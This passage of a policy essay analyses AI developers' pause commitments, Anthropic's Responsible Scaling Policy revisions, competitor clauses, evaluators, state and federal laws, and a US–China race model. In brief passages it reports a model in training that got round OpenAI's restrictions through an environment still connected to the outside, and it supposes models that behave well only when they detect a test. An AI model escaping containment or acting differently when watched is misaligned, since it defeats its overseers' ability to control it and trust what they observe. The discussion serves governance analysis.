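The simplest form is a unilateral commitment to stop at a stated level of danger. Outsiders can check whether the developer kept it without knowing anything about other companies. It makes the most sense to someone who thinks nearly any developer's system would end in catastrophe.

A developer that promises to stop when its models reach a stated level may cede the frontier by keeping that promise. If it wants to avoid this, it has a strong motive never to find that its models have reached that level. The signs are fairly easy to spot: the company keeps concluding that its models fall just short of the threshold, redefines the threshold, or rewrites the policy shortly before it would have applied.

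A developer that makes a conditional commitment promises to stop if its rivals do. It gives up little if they refuse, and it can still threaten to race. But if five companies each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, all five can keep training indefinitely without breaking their promises, and a single refusal frees the rest to continue. A company that is serious about stopping should be able to name the rivals it is waiting for and the evidence it would accept. It could also stop first for a fixed period, say six weeks, and extend the pause only if others joined.

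A developer can also promise to stop only while it has a clear lead. This cedes almost nothing, because the developer resumes work before anyone passes it, but the pause is short. A company that is three months ahead and wants to keep a two-month lead can stop for one month. That might be long enough to fix a badly built test environment, but not to solve a problem that needs years of research. The promise also lapses when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety. It would be a warning sign if a company advertised the world's best model while its safety documents denied that it had a significant lead.

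A promise never to fall below rivals' level of safety is the easiest to keep, because it requires only measures that another company has already found practical. It also helps good practices spread. But it sets no fixed minimum, so if no rival has decent safeguards, a company can keep the promise without having any.

### What happens when everyone may relax

Many safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a requirement because of what its rivals do. Suppose developer A tolerates a 1% chance that its system causes a catastrophe, B tolerates 3%, and C tolerates 10%. Each may relax to the level of its least careful rival. A and B both move to 10%, and C has no less careful rival to match, so all three end at 10%.

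The table shows the result under several rules, assuming each developer builds one system, takes as much risk as it tolerates, and fails or succeeds independently of the others.

| Rule | A | B | C | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their own limit | 1% | 3% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Everyone may relax to the weakest rival's level | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Everyone may relax, but must stay a point safer than the weakest rival | 9% | 9% | 10% | 25.5% |
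| Everyone must match the safest rival | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |

The competitor clause doubles the total risk, even though A and B can each truthfully claim to be no worse than C. Requiring them to stay slightly better than C barely reduces that risk.

Even 10% is a floor only if the developers judge each other correctly. They can't see inside one another's companies, and each has a reason to think badly of the others. If each developer thinks its weakest rival is one point worse than it really is, A and B move to 11%, C sees this and moves to 12%, and nothing in the rule stops them from going further.

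A developer that relaxes its standards all the way also undermines its case for staying in the race. In the break-even formula, the loss from stopping is q(r_l − r_c). Once A has moved to 10%, r_c equals r_l and the loss is zero, which removes the reason for wanting A at the frontier.

### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented example of a company switching from one kind of promise to another. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023.

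The policy consisted of if-then rules, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the latest rewrite. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more. According to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic was supposed to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

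This commitment always had an exception, although it sounds unilateral. Williams and Freund describe how the exception widened in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer, not necessarily a bad actor, passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act.

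| Version | In force from | Main change bearing on a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception for what competitors do; fewer fixed tests, and more time between rounds of testing |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
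| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; commitments about competitors added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic spells out that it may still pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
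| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research |

Some of the early changes were reasonable fixes. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not rush. Other changes looked more convenient for the company. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first had to apply ASL-3. A 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, already accused the company of weakening its promises.

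Anthropic's old policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it. But the company conceded that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that did not include the threshold.

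### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Anthropic's stated reason is the ceding argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but it thought the situation likely and was preparing for it.

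The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for the most capable systems. When AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. At that point, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results. A company could do all of these useful things and still have a model that a state could steal.

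Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It also added Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. If it finds that the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals are doing the same, it has to compare itself with those rivals in the Risk Report, and its board and the Trust have to approve.

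Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, still includes the promises about competitors in an appendix. They correspond to three of the forms above.

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
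- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if it must.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Since July a model has counted as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall pace of AI progress. AI tools could speed up research a great deal without meeting this threshold if something else slowed down and progress stayed level. So the promise to delay while in the lead didn't obviously cover Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public for months anyway. Pausing early is better in Gan's model, and a company that waits for this threshold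 may well wait too long.

The other difficulty is getting evidence about rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two policies might lead to similar decisions. But Anthropic rarely knows what its rivals have built or how well they guard it, and without that knowledge it stays with the requirements it started with, which are looser under the new policy.

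### The defence

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in an interview that TIME published on 24 February. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

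Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has a better argument, which doesn't depend on rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that as the higher thresholds approached, people inside the company understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting models from theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without something close to a long pause. The think tank RAND calls its own top level of security "currently not possible". The standard was thus out of reach in the time available, and perhaps for any company acting alone.

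The promise therefore put enormous pressure on staff to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky, who felt the pressure himself, doesn't think they gave in to it. This is how we should expect a unilateral commitment to fail. The same policy had worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

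Karnofsky also says that unilateral pauses were never the purpose. METR's original proposal had an escape clause requiring a company that went ahead because of its rivals to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. He also thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by the leader as an opportunity, but he doesn't name them, so nobody can check this.

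Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They say Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they think dropping the promise lost less than it seemed to. Their main worry is that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023 might copy the weaker promise without copying the reports.

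Karnofsky disclosed in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her, so he is not a neutral source. His account of the pressure is still believable because it reflects poorly on a policy he helped invent.

### The criticism

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a matter of trust. He writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. Karnofsky can say what he meant by the idea, but his absence makes him a weaker authority on what the company led people to believe.

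Several people who replied to Karnofsky remembered being told something different. One said that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. They had contrasted it with vaguer promises about not advancing the frontier, and had invited him to hold Anthropic to it. Others said that people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. These are recollections of private conversations, so outsiders can't verify them. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and Williams and Freund fault it for not correcting that impression.

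Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Anthropic changes its commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them, and they are partly right here. The company rewrote the policy two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out one of the thresholds. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he argues that waiting until the promise was about to constrain the company would have sent other developers a much worse signal. Duffy and Eadicicco note that the rewrite came the same week the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over its safeguards for military use, though they found no clear link.

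The criticism that seems hardest to answer is that Anthropic's commitment to pause bound it only as long as its leaders and board wanted to keep it, since they could change the policy whenever they agreed to. The same is true of the promises in version 3.0. To bind itself, a company would have to give somebody else the power to enforce the promise, for instance by writing it into contracts with customers or investors, or by letting an outside body veto changes. Anthropic has moved slightly in this direction. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and has to approve the reviewers, but the board only has to consult the Trust about changes to the policy.

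### Pausing without a promise

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run and paused general releases anyway. In April it had added a line to its policy, kept in the July version, saying it would "strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even in cases that its commitments don't cover. Supporters of the rewrite can fairly say that Anthropic paused without having promised to, and that no company is known to have stopped because of such a promise.

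But outsiders cannot predict a pause made at the company's discretion, so a rival deciding whether to slow down too could not have known about Anthropic's delay in advance. Outside pressure may also have contributed to the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came while the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

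### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The clause allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

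The rule in the third row of the table, keeping stronger safeguards than the other developer, reduced the total risk only from 27.1% to 25.5%. The test of overall risk could reduce it much more if OpenAI applied it honestly. If A alone relaxed its safeguards and its own risk rose from 1% to 9%, the total would rise from 13.6% to 20.6%, so A should fail the test and keep its safeguards.

Whether A adds those seven points depends on the kind of risk. If the danger is that terrorists will use a model to make a weapon, and they can already do so with C's model, then A's safeguards prevent little and A may do little harm by loosening them. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system, C's carelessness doesn't justify loosening A's safeguards, because A's system can also escape. A competitor clause is therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control,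 and a careful policy would have separate clauses for the two.

The public announcement is probably the most valuable of OpenAI's conditions, since it is the only one outsiders could check directly. It would also warn the other developers that one of them had started to relax its standards, before they all did the same.

Google DeepMind's clause was looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is close to a promise to act if rivals do, and it has the same weakness. A company could keep its word and still decline to adopt a protocol because one competitor hadn't.

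### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Engineers have long used safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and rail.

The important choice is when the commitment applies. Many promises apply when a company is about to release a model, but the model that got round OpenAI's restrictions in September was still in training, so a rule about releases could not have prevented it. A developer that had to explain in writing beforehand why its training environment would contain the model might have noticed that the environment was still connected to the outside.

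A safety case is much harder to write for a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to predict what the model will be able to do, then argue that the containment and monitoring will work even if the model is more capable than predicted. Nobody can write such a case for the strict standard described at the beginning, so OpenAI would have to stop if it took the requirement in this sense. If the requirement were only for a good argument that one training run is well contained, it might be attainable, and the ceding argument would be much weaker.

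The proposal also moves in the opposite direction from Anthropic's rewrite. Karnofsky sees an advantage in Risk Reports because they describe the level of risk, whatever it is, whereas a safety case exists only to show that the company has met a standard. He worries that staff will soften their findings when a bad one would halt the company. The same worry applies to OpenAI's proposal if the company that writes the safety case also decides whether it is good enough. An outside judge would help, though the company would still choose what evidence to collect.

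A rule of this kind would also cede ground if only one developer followed it. Amodei appears to agree, because in November he asked governments to block all developers from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). His company dropped roughly the same rule for itself in February.

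### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is the one remaining promise that does not depend on what rivals do.

The promise to stop applies only if Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. Failing to show that its own system is safe is not enough. A company that expected to need 20 years of research, and had two, could still think safe AI possible and keep going. Someone with a security mindset would stop because nobody has shown that the system is safe, whereas Amodei would stop only once persuaded that nobody can make it safe. In nearly every situation a developer is likely to face, nobody will have shown that the system is safe, but the developer could still believe that it can be made safe.

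Anthropic's experience with biological weapons risk suggests how wide the gap can be between being unable to show that a risk is low and having evidence that it is high. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky reported that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Whether a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory is a fairly concrete question, and it would be far harder to find out whether anyone can ever control a system more capable than its makers.

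Evidence could still accumulate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 5% chance that safe AI is impossible (odds of 1 to 19) and would stop if that chance reached 50%. Suppose too that each time a promising safety method breaks down on a more capable model, the failure is twice as likely if safe AI is impossible as it is if safe AI is possible. Four independent failures would raise the probability to 46%, and a fifth would raise it to 63%, at which point Anthropic would stop.

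But if Anthropic saw each failure as an ordinary engineering setback, only 1.1 times as likely in the bad world, it would take 31 of them. Two honest people could watch the same experiments and disagree for years about whether to stop. The people making this judgement also run a company that has just raised $81 billion from investors, so they have a strong incentive to see setbacks as ordinary.

The most relevant failures would involve loss of control. Dangerous behaviour might keep returning after training that seemed to have removed it. Methods for reading a model's goals might work on small models but fail on large ones. Models might behave well only when they could detect a test. The summer's test incidents are mild evidence of this sort. Anthropic responded to its own incidents by suspending its cybersecurity tests, which was sensible but far short of a stop.

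Anthropic could make the promise much more informative and still keep some discretion. Before anyone runs the experiments, it could publish its present estimate, the level at which it would stop, and a list of results that would change the estimate. It could also let people with no shares in the company decide whether those results had occurred. As of 4 December, Amodei's promise is one sentence in parentheses, and a rival or a regulator can't tell from it what Anthropic would have to see before stopping.

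## Removing the disadvantage by agreement or law

A vague promise gives rivals no reason to stop, but they have to follow a binding rule whether or not they agree with it. If every developer has to meet a standard, none of them falls behind the others by meeting it, so the argument about ceding frontier AI to less careful developers no longer applies among them.

An agreement or law removes the careful developer's disadvantage only if it binds every developer that could take the lead, including those abroad. Developers also have to be able to check on one another, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat first. The rule must be in force before anyone builds the system it forbids. It must also stop a developer that misses the standard, because one that only has to publish a report about the failure can still build the dangerous system.

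### What companies can agree among themselves

A company can slow down on its own. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman would slow OpenAI down without waiting for Congress, though Altman insisted that pacing is not stopping. Agreeing with competitors to build less, or to build later, is much harder. Amodei wrote the same month that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

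The main legal obstacle is competition law. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to hold back products is a standard example. Safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the society and rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

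AI companies that agreed with each other to stop training would rely on much the same argument. An agreement on a shared technical rule, such as keeping models in training off the internet, would be easier to defend because the companies could still compete on everything else. Companies can therefore agree most easily on precautions that delay them little, whereas the ceding argument is about precautions that delay them a lot.

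Conditional commitments raise the same antitrust problem. A company can announce that it will stop if its rivals do, but once the companies start negotiating terms, they are discussing a joint limit on output. Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, or it could impose the limit itself so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to commit not to cross common thresholds until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally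 likely options. Lower perplexity usually goes with greater capability.

Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because an inspector can measure it without learning how a company trained its model. But two companies' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Perplexity can also miss skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning, so the thresholds would need other measurements too, as Pachocki accepts. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it might start.

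### Evaluators inside the companies

An agreement to slow down does little good if nobody can check whether the others are keeping it. Embedded evaluators are meant to make that possible. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give them access similar to an employee's. In Amodei's plan, they check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. They examine the training process as well as finished models.

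Anthropic has let six METR researchers use its new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to those of its staff, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access they promised. Both accounts could be right if the evaluators can use the models freely but have less access to everything else.

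Evaluators checking a slowdown mainly need information beyond a company's finished models. An evaluator who can test every finished model but can't see what the company's chips are doing won't know whether a secret training run is under way. A company could show evaluators how much computing power each project uses without revealing its training methods.

METR's researchers work inside Anthropic at its invitation and can't order it to do anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government agency that can order the bank to change. The researchers can make a promise checkable, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests is most useful when the danger is only moderately high, but the company still has to make a promise worth checking.

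### The White House Accord and current law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Amodei considers it similar to his own proposal for evaluators.

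The Accord includes Meta and xAI, which scored much worse than Anthropic on the Future of Life Institute's index, so it covers American companies quite well. But it is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no court could make the company stop training a model.

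American state law mostly requires companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. Because developers write their own frameworks, a developer whose framework promises little can obey the law and still build a system that fails any demanding standard.

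Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He suspects that companies will prepare one document for the law and another that they actually use.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* finds that Illinois's SB 315 and these two laws have requirements in common. If so, the Illinois bill would also do more to inform the public than to stop a developer. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* described the three as "recent and pending" laws.

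The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Losing that market would hurt a developer, but it could still train models in California and use them internally, so the Commission can't stop it from reaching the frontier.

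OpenAI wants Congress to turn the parts the state laws have in common into a national law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". That would put every American developer under the same duties. Since those duties are mostly to report, the law would remove the disadvantage of being open about risk, which is worth doing, but a developer that stopped development would still be at a disadvantage.

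### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei has proposed a federal law that would let the government stop a developer. His five principles, set out on 30 November and summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares his proposals with the other rules, using the example of a developer that can't meet a demanding safety standard.

| Rule | Status on 4 December 2026 | What happens to that developer |
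|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing a court could enforce |
| California's SB 53 | In force | It reports, and faces a fine if it breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January | It reports |
| EU AI Act | In force | It could lose the European market |
| Amodei 1: risk assessments | Proposed | It reports, starting before training or internal use |
| Amodei 2: testing and auditing | Proposed | Testers could lead to a block on release or training |
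| Amodei 3: embedded evaluators | Proposed; partly in place at Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders can see the problem |
| Amodei 4: speed limit | Proposed | It waits before using the new model to build the next |
| Amodei 5: capability thresholds | Proposed | It stops until its safety measures catch up |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress | It stops, along with every other American developer |

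The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human help. Amodei wants Congress to bar developers from using a much stronger new model for capability research during the model's first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that he compared the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control.

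Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which it calls an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic thinks 60 days is the minimum for everybody but accepts only 14 when acting alone. These positions are consistent, because it is applying the ceding argument to itself. The difference also gives a rough idea of how much more caution a binding rule can obtain than a voluntary one, about four to six times as much in this case.

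Olle Häggström, who has been calling for developers to stop altogether, thinks the 14 days are almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

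Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer waits are too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He is right about the wait alone, but Amodei's fifth principle could stop the acceleration if the thresholds were strict enough.

How strict a safety law is depends partly on who has the burden of proof. When nobody can tell whether a new model is safe, developers can train it under a law that allows training unless an agency shows the model is dangerous, but not under one that forbids training until they show it is safe. Only the second kind of law requires a security mindset, and under present knowledge it would halt every developer it covers. Amodei rejects a halt, so he presumably means thresholds that companies can meet after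 some delay.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that judging models one at a time can work. In an essay described by Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine what a future model could do. Regulators might then approve dangerous models, and companies would continue as before with official approval. This is a strong objection to a system that approves models when their safety is uncertain. It is a weaker objection to a system that rejects them, but companies would then have much more reason to fight the law.

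Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason goes further than Amodei's. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes them as warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, better alignment wouldn't be enough to justify going ahead. But they present the post as a starting point for shared standards, and Common Dreams found Amodei's proposal more detailed. The OpenAI post can't make a careless company slow down until somebody sets a limit and has the power to enforce it.

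The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to the strict standard. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The act would not cede frontier AI to less careful American developers, because they would stop too.

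None of these proposals will become law quickly. The Democrats swept the midterm elections in November, and safety legislation is now more likely to pass, according to The Business Times. But Trump has opposed broad restrictions, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Pachocki thinks AI could accelerate its own development as early as 2027, so a law that took two years to pass could arrive too late to matter much.

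### Whether such rules protect incumbents

Critics often object that big AI companies ask for regulation to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, makes this complaint about Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that regulating frontier companies, which have large legal teams, would let them write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

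A rule that applies only near the frontier costs a small startup nothing directly. By the time a newcomer gets close enough to the leaders for the rule to apply, it is spending so much on chips that it can also afford lawyers. But the rule could still favor established companies if it required testing by licensed firms with long waiting lists. The established companies could get appointments, while a startup that had to wait six months might run out of money.

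The speed limit could work against the leader. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier. Suppose a law copied that wording and imposed a 90-day wait. A follower three months behind wouldn't have to wait, because its models wouldn't advance the frontier. If the wait delayed the leader by the full 90 days, the follower would catch up. To prevent this, the law would also have to cover followers' strongest models.

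The evidence is better for another kind of self-interest, in which incumbents support rules that sound strong but barely bind them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says the only federal bill that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. These terms are nearly the opposite of Amodei's principles, which let states go further than federal law and, as Mowshowitz quotes them, leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

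OpenAI's record is also mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that Brockman uses his own money, not the company's, to back Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules. But he also signed the November post asking for limits.

Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. This is a fair test, since a developer that claims it can't stop because its rivals won't should welcome a law that stops them all. If it opposes such a law, it is continuing for some reason other than the ceding argument.

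A rule that protects incumbents can still reduce the danger. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra close competitor makes the leader less careful. But OpenAI points out in its post that competition also prevents a concentration of power, so anyone worried about a few companies controlling very powerful AI has to weigh that benefit against the gain in safety from having fewer competitors.

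### The China objection

A national law can't bind developers in another country, so the usual argument in Washington is that American rules would cede the lead to China. This objection applies to some rules more than others. A company can assess risks and let evaluators in without falling seven months behind, but a long halt, or a wait that recurs with every generation of models, could use up the whole lead.

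With working leads of seven to 12 months, developers could wait 90 days once and still be ahead. Four such waits could shorten the lead by up to a year. The actual loss should be smaller, since work continues during a wait and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if China had to push the frontier forward itself instead of following. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten export controls (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). According to The Business Times, lawmakers are trying to add the bills to a defence bill that has to pass before the end of the year, and one of them would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad.

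In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) extends his earlier model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress by copying, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, though as before, the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

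Some domestic safety rules backfire in this model. If we ignore the follower, a cap on monthly risk lowers the danger posed by the leader's systems from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the cap raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes researchers use an older model, much like Amodei's speed limit, raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and it has a dangerous system of its own and less safety knowledge.

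A different domestic rule works much better. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%, because the delay comes earlier and the leader does more safety research. The China objection therefore holds only for some domestic rules, and anyone who raises it should say which rule they mean.

Gan also tests ways of widening the lead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls do, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving how fast the follower copies the leader extends it to 14.9. This suggests that a government worried about China should care a great deal about stolen models and leaked methods, though it doesn't prove that security is a better use of effort than export controls, because the two changes aren't equally difficult.

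After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Each side could use the channel to warn the other about an escaped system, but the channel doesn't limit what either side may build. Trump said the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

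### A lone pause and a mutual pause

Gan's model can compare a pause by the leading country alone with a pause by both countries. In either case, computing power moves from capability research to safety work during the pause.

A lone pause can last at most 12 months before the follower overtakes, and a pause of that length cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. But a mutual pause can last longer, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months.

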